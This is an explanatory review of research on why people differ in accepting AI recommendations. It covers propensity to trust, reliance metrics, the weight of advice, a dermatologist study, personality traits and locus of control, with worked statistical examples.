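# Individual differences in accepting AI recommendations: trust, risk attitude, stress and fatigue

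## Trust, reliance and the difference between traits and states

AI systems now give advice on medical images, loan applications and many everyday questions, and in most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. People who receive the same advice often use it differently. Suppose two dermatologists judge a skin lesion benign from the same photograph, but an AI system rates it as probably malignant. One dermatologist changes the diagnosis and the other keeps it. The difference may come from something lasting, such as a general readiness to trust technology, or something temporary, such as fatigue at the end of a long clinic. Or the one who kept the diagnosis may have noticed a detail that the other missed.

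The study of these differences draws on two older lines of research. One concerns trust in automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers, and has grown since the 1980s, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. The other is research in the psychology of judgement on how people use advice from other people. Research on AI advice took its usual definition of trust from the first and its standard experiment from the second.

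### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's recommendation.

Lee and See describe several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Trust Us*, a theoretical paper on the competing definitions of trust, proposes a model in which a person weighs trust against perceived risk before forming any intention to rely. A doctor could think well of a diagnostic system and still refuse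 to act on its advice when a mistake would kill a patient.

People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. The same customer might trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice as mistaken. Trust questionnaires and records of decisions therefore measure different things, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that some researchers call following advice "demonstrated trust". This term obscures the difference because it describes reliance.

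People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

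### Traits, states and the three layers of trust

A trait is a characteristic that stays fairly stable over months or years, while a state, such as stress or fatigue, changes over minutes, hours or days. Propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust before any experience with a particular system, is a trait. It may influence trust in a given system at a given moment, but the two are distinct.

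Trust between people has both a stable and a changeable part. Weiss, Michels and colleagues (2021) found that everyday trust varied from one encounter to the next, depending on factors such as conflicts of interest, uncertain information and how close the two people were. A person's average level of trust was related to more lasting characteristics, including general trust and the belief that one side's gain is the other's loss. A trait in this sense is a tendency around which behaviour varies, so the same person can trust in one encounter and not in the next.

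For automation, the most common map of these influences comes from Hoff and Bashir (2015), whose review, also titled *Trust in automation*, covered 127 studies from 101 papers. They divide trust into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is the enduring tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Culture, age, gender and personality influence it.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use, which include the task and its risks but also the person's own condition, such as mood.
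- Learned trust rests on what the person knows of the system, from its reputation or from using it, and so changes with experience.

Traits belong mostly to the dispositional layer and states to the situational one. The match is approximate because situations also include factors outside the person, such as a case that is difficult for everybody.

The distinction between traits and states affects how well a study can establish causes. Researchers can randomly assign people to a hurried or an unhurried group, and then attribute a difference in reliance to the hurry. Because they cannot assign personality this way, studies of traits compare people who already differ, and who may also differ in age, expertise or experience with computers. Researchers who rely on one questionnaire in a single session can also mistake a state for a trait, since tiredness may affect a participant's answers.

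### The advice-taking experiment

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to the judge-advisor framework from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides how to use it. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a version of this design with two or more steps. Most of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so there are fewer results for professionals.

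If a person's final answer and an AI's advice are both "malignant", researchers can tell whether the advice changed the person's answer only if they recorded an answer before the person saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

Take a task with two possible answers, so that in every disagreement exactly one side is right. Let $C$ be the number of disagreements in which the AI is correct and $W$ the number in which it is wrong. Let $c$ and $w$ be the number of times the person switches to the AI's answer in each group. Then:

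$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{c+w}{C+W}$$

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{c}{C} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{C-c}{C}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{W-w}{W} \qquad \text{over-reliance} = \frac{w}{W}$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial mistakes that they corrected after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that they kept after receiving wrong advice. Each is 100% minus the error beside it, so two numbers are enough to describe a person's reliance. One number alone can be very misleading, because someone who always ignores the AI has perfect relative self-reliance.

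Where the answer is a number on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice, the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If a doctor first estimates a 40% chance of malignancy, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and revises to 50%, the doctor has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.25.

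Schemmer and colleagues used the two-step design to test whether explanations change reliance. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's classification. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). The groups' behaviour differed even though their average trust ratings, based on four questionnaire items, were practically the same (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

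Definitions of over-reliance vary, and the choice of definition can greatly change the measured rate. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 skin lesions with advice from an AI that was wrong on five of them. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong. The final answer was wrong in 82 of these cases, which gives an over-reliance rate of 14%. An older convention counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, even if the dermatologist was wrong from the start. By that convention, the rate in the same data is 625 out of 1,115, or 56%. Some authors instead divide by all disagreements.

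### One switch rate, two kinds of decision-maker

Consider two people who each disagree with an AI 40 times. The AI is right in 25 of the disagreements and wrong in 15.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (of 25) | 15 | 20 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (of 15) | 6 | 1 |
| Switch rate | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 40% | 20% |
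| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 93% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 7% |
| Correct final answers (of 40) | 24 | 34 |

A and B both switch 21 times, so a study that recorded only the switch rate could not distinguish them, but B ends with ten more correct answers. A would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation, which yields 25 correct answers. The table shows why Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reject agreement and switch rate as sufficient measures of an AI's effect on decisions.

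Suppose a trait leads a person like A to switch to the AI's answer five more times. If the AI is right all five times, A's score rises from 24 to 29. If it is wrong all five times, the score drops to 19. If the five switches are spread at random over the 19 disagreements in which A had held firm (the AI was right in 10 and wrong in 9), the expected gain is about a quarter of one answer. A trait that raises acceptance can therefore improve decisions, worsen them or barely change them. The outcome depends on which advice the person newly accepts and on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the literature often conflates reliance with decision quality.

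Even the better measures score each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct, which the person could not know at the time. Someone who accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, from a usually accurate system and with no visible sign of error, may have decided sensibly and still count as over-reliant. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding for this kind of reason. They propose using as a benchmark the best performance that somebody could reach by combining the human's and the AI's information. Few experiments on individual differences apply this benchmark, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance remain the practical choice. A score of 100% on both is best read as an upper limit that no one should expect to reach.

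### Reading correlations, odds ratios and indirect effects

A correlation ($r$) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), what participants said about relying on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it. Squaring this gives 0.18, so the questionnaire accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on the questionnaire has about a 64% chance of being in the upper half for behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The questionnaire is therefore related to behaviour but is a poor basis for judging an individual. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since following advice may affect what people later say about relying on it.

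Researchers use odds ratios when the outcome is yes or no, such as accepting or rejecting advice. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The odds were therefore 0.67 and 0.61, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.91. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.69 to 1.20. This range includes 1, so explanations may have made overriding rarer, more common or neither.

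For a trait, researchers usually report the odds ratio per standard deviation, a measure of spread. In a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. An odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation means that the odds of accepting advice are 1.5 times as high for a person who scores one standard deviation higher. The probability of acceptance rises by a factor of less than 1.5, for example from 50% to 60% or from 10% to about 14%.

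An indirect effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that runs through a third. If one extra point of propensity to trust goes with half a point more trust in the system, and one extra point of trust goes with 0.05 more weight of advice, the indirect effect is the product, 0.025. Küper and colleagues found an indirect effect of 0.024 among their dermatologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.042. This means that a dermatologist one point higher on the five-point propensity scale moved a further 2.4% of the way towards the AI's answer through greater trust. The design cannot establish that this effect is causal, because the dermatologists rated their trust after they had used the system, and the order of the steps is an assumption of the model.

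By the same route, dermatologists more inclined to trust accepted more of the AI's correct advice and more of its incorrect advice. For each extra point of propensity to trust, relative AI reliance was 0.025 higher and relative self-reliance was 0.030 lower. When only the AI or the dermatologist was right, it was the AI in 1,384 cases and the dermatologist in 569. On those counts, raising everyone's propensity by one point would correct roughly 35 wrong answers and make about 17 right ones wrong, out of 5,352.

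## How a general readiness to trust affects the use of AI advice

Studies find that people with a lasting readiness to trust are more accepting of AI advice, but the difference is much clearer in how much trust they report than in whether they change their answers. Some difference makes sense, because people who expect machines to work have less reason to resist a recommendation.

### What the questionnaires ask

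The idea of a general propensity to trust first concerned trust between people. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (Scholz, Kraus and Miller, 2024) traces it to the psychologist Julian Rotter, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that people extend their expectations about particular individuals to people in general, and that this general expectation is a stable part of personality.

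Researchers measure the trait by asking people how far they agree with general statements. In the dermatologist study, Küper and colleagues used six statements about technology, such as "Technology is reliable", answered on a five-point scale. They measured trust separately, with five statements about the AI the dermatologists had just used, such as "I believe in the system". The two sets are similar in form, so a person who tends to agree with statements of any kind will score high on both.

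Trust questionnaires differ widely in what they measure. Scholz and colleagues collected 52 of them, with 609 items, and could fit only 315 to their definition of propensity to trust. Some of the others concerned something else, such as whether a person enjoys using automated systems. Two studies that both report an effect of "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

Scholz and colleagues built a 14-item scale from this pool. It has four components: belief in the competence of machines ("Automated technological systems are very capable"), belief in their goodwill, belief in their integrity, and "trusting stance", which means being willing to trust, and comfortable trusting, when the outcome is uncertain. Participants considered about a third of the items on goodwill and integrity unanswerable for technology, but their answers to those items followed the same pattern as their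 answers to the rest. People who scored high on one component mostly scored high on the others (the median correlation was 0.78), so a single total is a reasonable summary. Scores were also fairly stable over about a year, as one would expect of a trait.

### Trust in people, trust in technology and expectations of machines

Scholz and colleagues gave 669 British adults two versions of their trust items, one about people and one about automated technology. The correlation between the two was 0.45. At that level, roughly 65% of the people in the upper half for trusting other people would also be in the upper half for trusting technology. The correlation is too weak for either scale to substitute for the other.

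In a later session, the same participants watched short videos of two robots, then rated how trustworthy each robot was and whether they would want to use it. Propensity to trust technology predicted both ratings better than propensity to trust people did. Depending on the outcome, it explained 1 to 17 percentage points of variation beyond what propensity to trust people explained.

This advantage disappeared when participants had to make a choice. In the trust game, a player receives £10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return some of it. Participants imagined playing once with a stranger and once with an unfamiliar robot. Both kinds of propensity predicted how much they sent, but the technology scale predicted the amount sent to the robot no better than the other scale did. The game was hypothetical and the robot had no face or history,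 so participants may have treated the two partners similarly.

Two related ideas from automation research are easy to confuse with propensity to trust. The perfect automation schema combines the expectation that machines perform almost perfectly with all-or-nothing thinking, in which a machine is useless if it makes one mistake. Complacency potential is a person's tendency to leave automation unwatched, for example by not checking an autopilot's readings while busy with something else.

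A high rate of acceptance can have several causes. A person with a high propensity to trust may accept a recommendation after examining it carefully, while a complacent person accepts it because they haven't examined it. Someone with a strong perfect automation schema may accept everything until the first visible error and very little afterwards. An experiment that never reveals the AI's errors during the task, such as the dermatologist study, is unlikely to detect this all-or-nothing thinking.

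There is no good basis for ranking all four measures as predictors of accepted AI advice, because Küper and colleagues measured only propensity to trust technology, and Scholz and colleagues compared only the two propensity scales. Their comparison supports asking about technology rather than people, but only for predicting ratings of a machine and stated intentions to use it. A narrower scale, such as one about medical AI, might predict better still, but Scholz and colleagues point out that a very narrow scale predicts little outside its own field.

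### Why the effect shrinks on the way to a decision

A general readiness to trust comes before the steps from trust to reliance that Lee and See describe. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes trust propensity, perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour from one another and from the system's actual trustworthiness. In this model, people judge a system from cues, and their judgement is accurate only if relevant cues are available and they notice and use them properly.

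Factors unrelated to the propensity to trust affect each step. A doctor who generally trusts technology may have heard that this system performs badly on dark skin. Another may trust the system but already feel sure about the case. A third may be unsure and trust the system, but have nothing to change because its advice matches their own judgement.

Correlations along such a chain multiply, as the parts of an indirect effect do. If propensity affects reliance only through trust, and the relations are linear, then:

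$$r_{\text{propensity, reliance}} = r_{\text{propensity, trust}} \times r_{\text{trust, reliance}}$$

Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answer, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If propensity to trust correlated with trust in the AI at 0.5, a strong link by the standards of personality research, multiplying the two correlations would give 0.12. Propensity would then account for only about 1.4% of the variation in reliance. A person in the upper half for propensity would have a 54% chance of being in the upper half for reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

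### What happened among the dermatologists

Küper and colleagues recruited most of their participants through one email to the members of the German dermatologists' professional association. The 223 participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate. Participants rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating on a second slider beside it and could change their own. The AI's ratings were always between 15 and 25 or between 75 and 85, so none indicated complete certainty.

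The dermatologists made little use of the AI's advice, moving on average about a tenth of the way towards its rating. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384), a measure called relative AI reliance. They kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, which is called relative self-reliance. Over the whole experiment, 142 wrong answers became right and 88 right answers became wrong. This raised accuracy from 64% to 65%, whereas accepting every recommendation would have raised it to 79%.

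On these counts, the dermatologists gave up a right answer (14% of the time) more readily than a wrong one (10%). The scoring explains part of this difference. A rating counted as correct only if it was 61 or higher for a malignant lesion, or 40 or lower for a benign one. A dermatologist who rated a malignant lesion at 65 would lose a correct answer by moving seven points, to 58, while one who rated it at 35 would have to move 26 points, to 61, to gain one. By the weight of advice, which doesn't depend on these cut-offs, dermatologists moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages round to 0.1.

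The indirect effect of 0.024 for each point of propensity is very small on the dermatologists' slider. Suppose a dermatologist rates a lesion at 30 and the AI rates it at 80. With an average response, the dermatologist moves a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating, to 35. A colleague whose propensity score is one point higher would move about 1.2 points further (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1), to just over 36. If the least trusting dermatologist possible moved to 35, the most trusting would move to just under 40, and both would still have called the lesion benign.

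Propensity to trust can therefore change a diagnosis only where the first rating was already borderline. It hardly matters for a dermatologist assessing one difficult lesion, but across a screening programme with hundreds of thousands of images it could change a noticeable number of diagnoses, some for the better and some for the worse.

One figure in the study makes trust appear more powerful than it was. Küper and colleagues write that trust explained up to 24.1% of the variance in reliance, referring to relative AI reliance. The test statistic printed beside that figure ($F = 13.9$ with 1 and 222 degrees of freedom) implies a share of about 6%:

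$$R^2 = \frac{13.9}{13.9 + 222} \approx 0.059$$

The square root of 0.059 is 0.243, so the published percentage is probably the correlation, not its square. Squaring the 21% given for relative self-reliance in the same way reduces it to about 4%.

Experience had the opposite effect to propensity to trust. Each additional year in dermatology was associated with 0.001 less weight on the AI's advice through lower trust, so by these rounded figures, about 24 years of practice would offset one point of propensity. Experience also reduced reliance independently of trust. More experienced dermatologists were less easily misled by wrong advice but also less easily corrected by correct advice, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points among those with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

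Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how close to either end each dermatologist had set the slider. Confident dermatologists moved the slider less, but confidence did not alter the relation between trust and reliance, so there is no sign that trust matters only to people who are unsure.

The evidence on propensity to trust has two weaknesses. Küper and colleagues planned a single model containing all the traits but dropped it because it fitted the data poorly. They analysed each trait separately instead, which cannot show whether propensity still matters among dermatologists with equal experience. The propensity statements also came in the same part of the survey as the trust statements, which referred to the AI the dermatologists had used. A frustrating half hour with a poor AI could lower a person's agreement with "Technology is reliable", and the answer would then partly reflect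 a reaction to that AI instead of a readiness to trust that existed before they used it.

### Lay people, bank employees and financial advice

The dermatologist study repeated an experiment from *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance* (Küper and Krämer, 2024), in which 250 people from the general public assigned artworks to periods with an AI's help. In that earlier experiment, three traits predicted trust in the AI, and trust in turn affected reliance. The traits were propensity to trust, affinity for technology (an inclination to spend time exploring technical systems), and control beliefs (confidence in one's ability to master technical problems).

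Only propensity to trust had the same effect among the dermatologists as among the art classifiers. Affinity for technology and control beliefs predicted neither the dermatologists' trust nor their reliance. The dermatologists also trusted the AI less than the art classifiers did and accepted less of its advice, whether correct or incorrect.

Küper and colleagues suggest that expertise accounts for the contrast. People who know little about art periods can judge the advice only by their attitude to technology, whereas dermatologists can check it against the lesion. This explanation is plausible, and would mean that traits matter more when people know less about the task. But the two groups also saw different kinds of images and faced different stakes, because a wrong diagnosis can be fatal. A convincing test would therefore vary expertise within one task.

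Outside the laboratory, the evidence covers only people's intentions to use AI. *Trust in AI Revisited* surveyed 97 employees of a large Swiss bank, using the same items as an earlier study in which Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) had asked students about ChatGPT. Both studies found that people with a higher propensity to trust saw AI as more trustworthy, and that this contributed to their intention to use it. The one difference was that how well people thought the AI performed predicted trust among the students but not, to a statistically significant degree, among the bank employees. *Trust in AI Revisited* takes this as a sign that disposition may matter more than the system's qualities. A sample of 97 is too small to support that conclusion, because a moderate effect of performance could easily have failed to reach significance. The survey also didn't test whether the employees would follow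 a particular recommendation, or whether that recommendation would be a good one.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 American adults to evaluate advice on personal finance, such as whether to pay off a credit card or buy a laptop. Each participant rated four pieces of advice written in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online community. Participants one standard deviation higher in general trust in AI trusted the advice more, by 0.20 standard deviations on average, and were more willing to follow it, by 0.23. Most of this association disappeared when the analysis controlled for how participants judged the advice, including its clarity and how knowledgeable its source seemed. General trust in AI seems to have led participants to judge the advice more favourably and therefore to trust it more.

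Only about a third of the advice participants rated was in the AI style, and many participants saw no label or a false one. If general trust in AI raised ratings across all this material, the effect may partly reflect a habit of giving favourable ratings.

Participants who worried that a piece of advice might be harmful or misleading trusted it less, especially if they had a low propensity to trust other people. The average association between worry and trust was −0.125. The interaction that Kapadia and colleagues report would make it roughly −0.18 for someone one standard deviation below the average in propensity to trust, and −0.07 for someone one standard deviation above. This suggests that trusting people notice the same danger signs as anyone else but give them less weight. If the pattern carried over into behaviour, they could rely too much on AI advice because they would discount signs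 that it might be wrong.

### Attachment anxiety and advice without a human adviser

A person's trust in other people can also differ from their trust in machines. Attachment style is a lasting pattern in how a person approaches close relationships, and psychologists describe it along two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. People high in attachment anxiety want support but fear rejection, while those high in attachment avoidance prefer to keep their distance.

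Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, tested whether attachment anxiety and avoidance affect the use of advice. In their first experiment, 196 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice from either an AI or a human, and estimated again. Participants with higher attachment anxiety relied more on the AI's advice, while reliance on human advice hardly varied with anxiety. Avoidance made no clear difference to the use of either kind of advice.

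Shu and colleagues suggest that advice from a machine carries no social threat, so an anxious person can take it without exposing themselves to another person's judgement. This explanation fits the results, although neither experiment seems to have measured fear of judgement directly.

In their second experiment, they randomly gave 248 people one of three tasks designed to bring on a secure, anxious or avoidant frame of mind, and then repeated the weight estimates. The results matched those of the first experiment. Random assignment makes a causal interpretation much safer, but only for a temporary frame of mind, and a lifelong disposition may not have the same effect.

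These two experiments recorded what people did with the advice, so they are more informative than a survey of intentions, but they don't show whether anxious participants became more accurate. Shu and colleagues warn of over-reliance, because a preference for the AI that comes from the absence of a human adviser doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

### Do the questionnaires predict behaviour?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still object that questionnaire answers mostly predict other questionnaire answers. Someone who ticks "agree" for a general statement about technology does the same for a specific one a few minutes later, and the researcher records this as a link between propensity to trust and trust.

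In the financial advice study, for example, participants rated the statements "I would trust this advice if I were in X's situation" and "If I were in X's situation, I would feel comfortable following this advice" one directly after the other. Few people would probably agree with one and disagree with the other. The full statistical model, in which trust was the strongest predictor, explained 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance, whereas trust explained about 6% of the variation in the dermatologists' behaviour. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models contain different predictors and the tasks have little in common, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the similar wording of the statements may account for part of it.

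The clearest support for the objection comes from *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), which measured stated trust and behaviour in the same people. In the study, 40 participants used a travel assistant for public transport in virtual reality. Propensity to trust technology predicted how much they said they trusted the assistant, but not the trust that the researchers inferred from their behaviour. Explanations also raised stated trust without changing behaviour.

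However, 40 people are too few to show whether propensity to trust affects behaviour. In a sample of that size, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is near 0.12, as the multiplication above suggests, an experiment with 40 participants would nearly always miss it. The result is therefore consistent with no effect and with the small effect that the dermatologist study implies.

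Trust in a specific system is a better predictor of whether people use its advice than a general readiness to trust, as one would expect from a measure closer to the decision. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight factual claims with an AI's verdict and supporting documents in front of them. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its verdict more often, with a correlation of 0.425.

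That is well above the 0.24 among the dermatologists, but the study's design may explain some of the difference. Warren and colleagues did not record a first answer, so a participant who agreed with the AI from the start counts as having followed it. Participants also rated their trust only at the end, so their use of the AI's verdicts may have influenced those ratings.

The paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and following the AI within each of the three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which is inconsistent with its overall correlation of 0.425. The groups barely differed from one another, so pooling them could not turn three negative correlations into a strongly positive one. The three values average −0.29, exactly the correlation reported elsewhere in the paper between trust and the use of the supporting documents. Most likely, the two sets of figures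 were mixed up. The overall figure agrees with the regression results printed next to it.

Participants who trusted the AI more were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the evidence in the documents, and more likely to say they had used the AI's explanations. Participants used the AI's verdict for 73% of the claims on which it was right and 36% of those on which it was wrong, so they relied on some wrong advice that the evidence could have exposed. Warren and colleagues did not analyse trust separately for right and wrong verdicts, so we can't tell whether participants who trusted the AI more accepted more wrong verdicts because they checked the evidence less.

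There is a reply to the sceptic, which is that behaviour is a noisy measure too. The 569 cases in which a dermatologist was right and the AI wrong come to between two and three per person. A relative self-reliance score based on three lesions can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and one unusual image can move a dermatologist from the top to the middle. No questionnaire could predict such a score well, however valid it was. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

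$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{questionnaire}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

Reliability here runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfectly repeatable measure. The dermatologists' trust questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.9. Küper and colleagues do not report the reliability of the weight of advice, averaged over 24 lesions. If it were 0.5, which is a guess, the observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true one of about 0.36, and trust would explain 13% of the variation in reliance instead of 6%. About seven eighths of the variation in how far dermatologists followed the AI would still be unrelated to their stated trust in it. General propensity to trust, which affects reliance through trust in the AI, would explain even less.

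## Personality and thinking style

Psychologists usually treat propensity to trust as one part of agreeableness, a broader personality trait. Propensity to trust explains so little of how far people follow an AI that broad personality traits are unlikely to explain more, and the evidence mostly supports this. Thinking style is more promising because how people work through a problem could affect whether they notice a wrong recommendation, even if they trust AI as much as others do.

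### The Big Five

Most personality research describes people by five broad traits, the Big Five. A person rates how well a few dozen short statements describe them, and the answers give a score on each trait. All five could affect how someone treats AI advice, though for most there are reasons to expect an effect in either direction.

- Agreeable people are warm, helpful and cooperative. They tend to expect good intentions from others and may extend this to a machine.
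- People high in neuroticism are often anxious or moody, while people low in it are emotionally stable. An anxious person may expect advice to turn out badly, but may also doubt their own answer and want reassurance.
- Extraverts are sociable, energetic and assertive. They tend to trust other people more, which may carry over to machines, but an assertive person may also be slow to give up an opinion.
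- Open people are curious and like new experiences. They may be keen to try an AI system, or may prefer to work out the answer themselves.
- Conscientious people are organised and careful. They may check every recommendation, or they may feel that a careful person uses all the help available.

*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) includes a meta-analysis of 592 results from 120 studies of trust in AI. A meta-analysis averages the findings of many studies, giving larger ones more weight. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) covers 26 studies in which people met physical robots. The table gives the average correlations, with an asterisk on those that differ reliably from zero.

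| Trait | Trust in AI (Yu) | Acceptance of robots (Esterwood and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.10* | 0.20* |
| Emotional stability | 0.11* | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.25* |
| Openness | 0.04 | 0.24* |
| Conscientiousness | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Agreeableness is the only trait with a reliable average in both columns, and its average for trust in AI is tiny. A person in the upper half for agreeableness has about a 53% chance of being in the upper half for trust. Yu already corrected the average for measurement error, so better questionnaires would not raise it.

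Extraversion and openness look more important for accepting robots than for accepting AI in general. This may be partly because Esterwood and colleagues counted many things as acceptance, including enjoyment, anxiety and the impression that the robot was sociable. An extravert may enjoy a robot's company, which an AI's on-screen estimate doesn't provide. In most of the studies whose task they could classify, the robot chatted with people or moved objects. In only one did it try to influence a person's attitude or behaviour, the task closest to giving advice.

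The robot figures may also be too high, because Esterwood and colleagues found signs that studies with strong positive correlations were more likely to be published. Their average for openness comes from only 322 people.

### Conflicting results on openness and extraversion

Yu estimates that openness has an average correlation of 0.04 with trust in AI, but that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie below −0.19 or above 0.27. Openness is therefore more likely to matter in opposite directions in different settings than not to matter at all. For agreeableness and emotional stability, the correlations varied between studies no more than chance would produce.

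Studies of self-driving cars disagree on how openness relates to trust. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a study in which people higher in openness said they trusted automated driving less. In a simulator, they also monitored the system more often and took over the controls more often, earlier and for longer. Perhaps open people prefer demanding tasks and so leave less to the machine. But a second study found conflicting results on openness, and a third found no relation between openness and trust.

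The findings on extraversion were also mixed. In the simulator study, extraverts reported less trust in automated driving but behaved no differently. In the third study, extraverts and agreeable people were more trusting of other people, and people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more.

Surveys of general attitudes to AI differ on which traits matter. In *Attitudes towards AI*, agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that predicted a favourable view, with a standardised coefficient of 0.29. Openness narrowly missed statistical significance. In *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese survey, openness and conscientiousness correlated most strongly with positive attitudes (0.30 each, compared with 0.21 for agreeableness). Culture may explain some of these differences. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) found that conscientiousness mattered more in an Arab sample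 and openness mattered more in a British one. Personality as a whole had less influence than the researchers had expected.

A favourable view of AI also doesn't mean that someone will accept a particular recommendation. Agreeableness seems to affect what people say about trust more than what they do. *Polymorphism of the Oxytocin Receptor Gene Modulates Behavioral and Attitudinal Trust* reports both measures for trust between people. Agreeableness correlated with stated trust at 0.33 among women and 0.40 among men, but its correlations with trusting behaviour were only 0.12 and 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero.

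If agreeableness affects reliance on AI advice only through trust, we can estimate its effect as we did for propensity to trust, by multiplying two correlations. Agreeableness has a correlation of 0.10 with trust, and trust had a correlation of 0.24 with reliance among the dermatologists, so the correlation between agreeableness and reliance would be 0.024. An experiment would need roughly 13,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Experiments on advice usually have a few hundred, so their failure to find an effect of agreeableness is very weak evidence that none exists.

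### Locus of control

People with an internal locus of control believe that what happens to them depends mostly on their own actions, while those with an external locus attribute more to luck, circumstances or other people. People who feel responsible for every outcome might resist advice, since following a bad suggestion would feel like their own mistake.

Sharan and Romano (2020) tested this idea alongside the Big Five in an early experiment, reported in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*. In each of ten rounds of a card game, 171 volunteers saw four numbered cards and guessed whether a fifth, face-down card was higher or lower than the fourth. One group played unaided. The other two saw an arrow pointing to one of the answers, which one group believed came from earlier players and the other believed came from an AI. In fact, both the arrows and the feedback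 on whether each guess was right were random.

None of the Big Five predicted how often people followed the arrow. Participants who scored higher on neuroticism reported less trust in the suggestions, once the analysis accounted for locus of control and the other traits, but they did not follow significantly fewer of them. People with a more internal locus of control followed slightly fewer suggestions (r = −0.17). Sharan and Romano present this as their main result, but the p-value was 0.083, above the usual significance limit of 0.05. If locus of control made no difference, about 8% of such experiments would still produce a correlation at least this strong.

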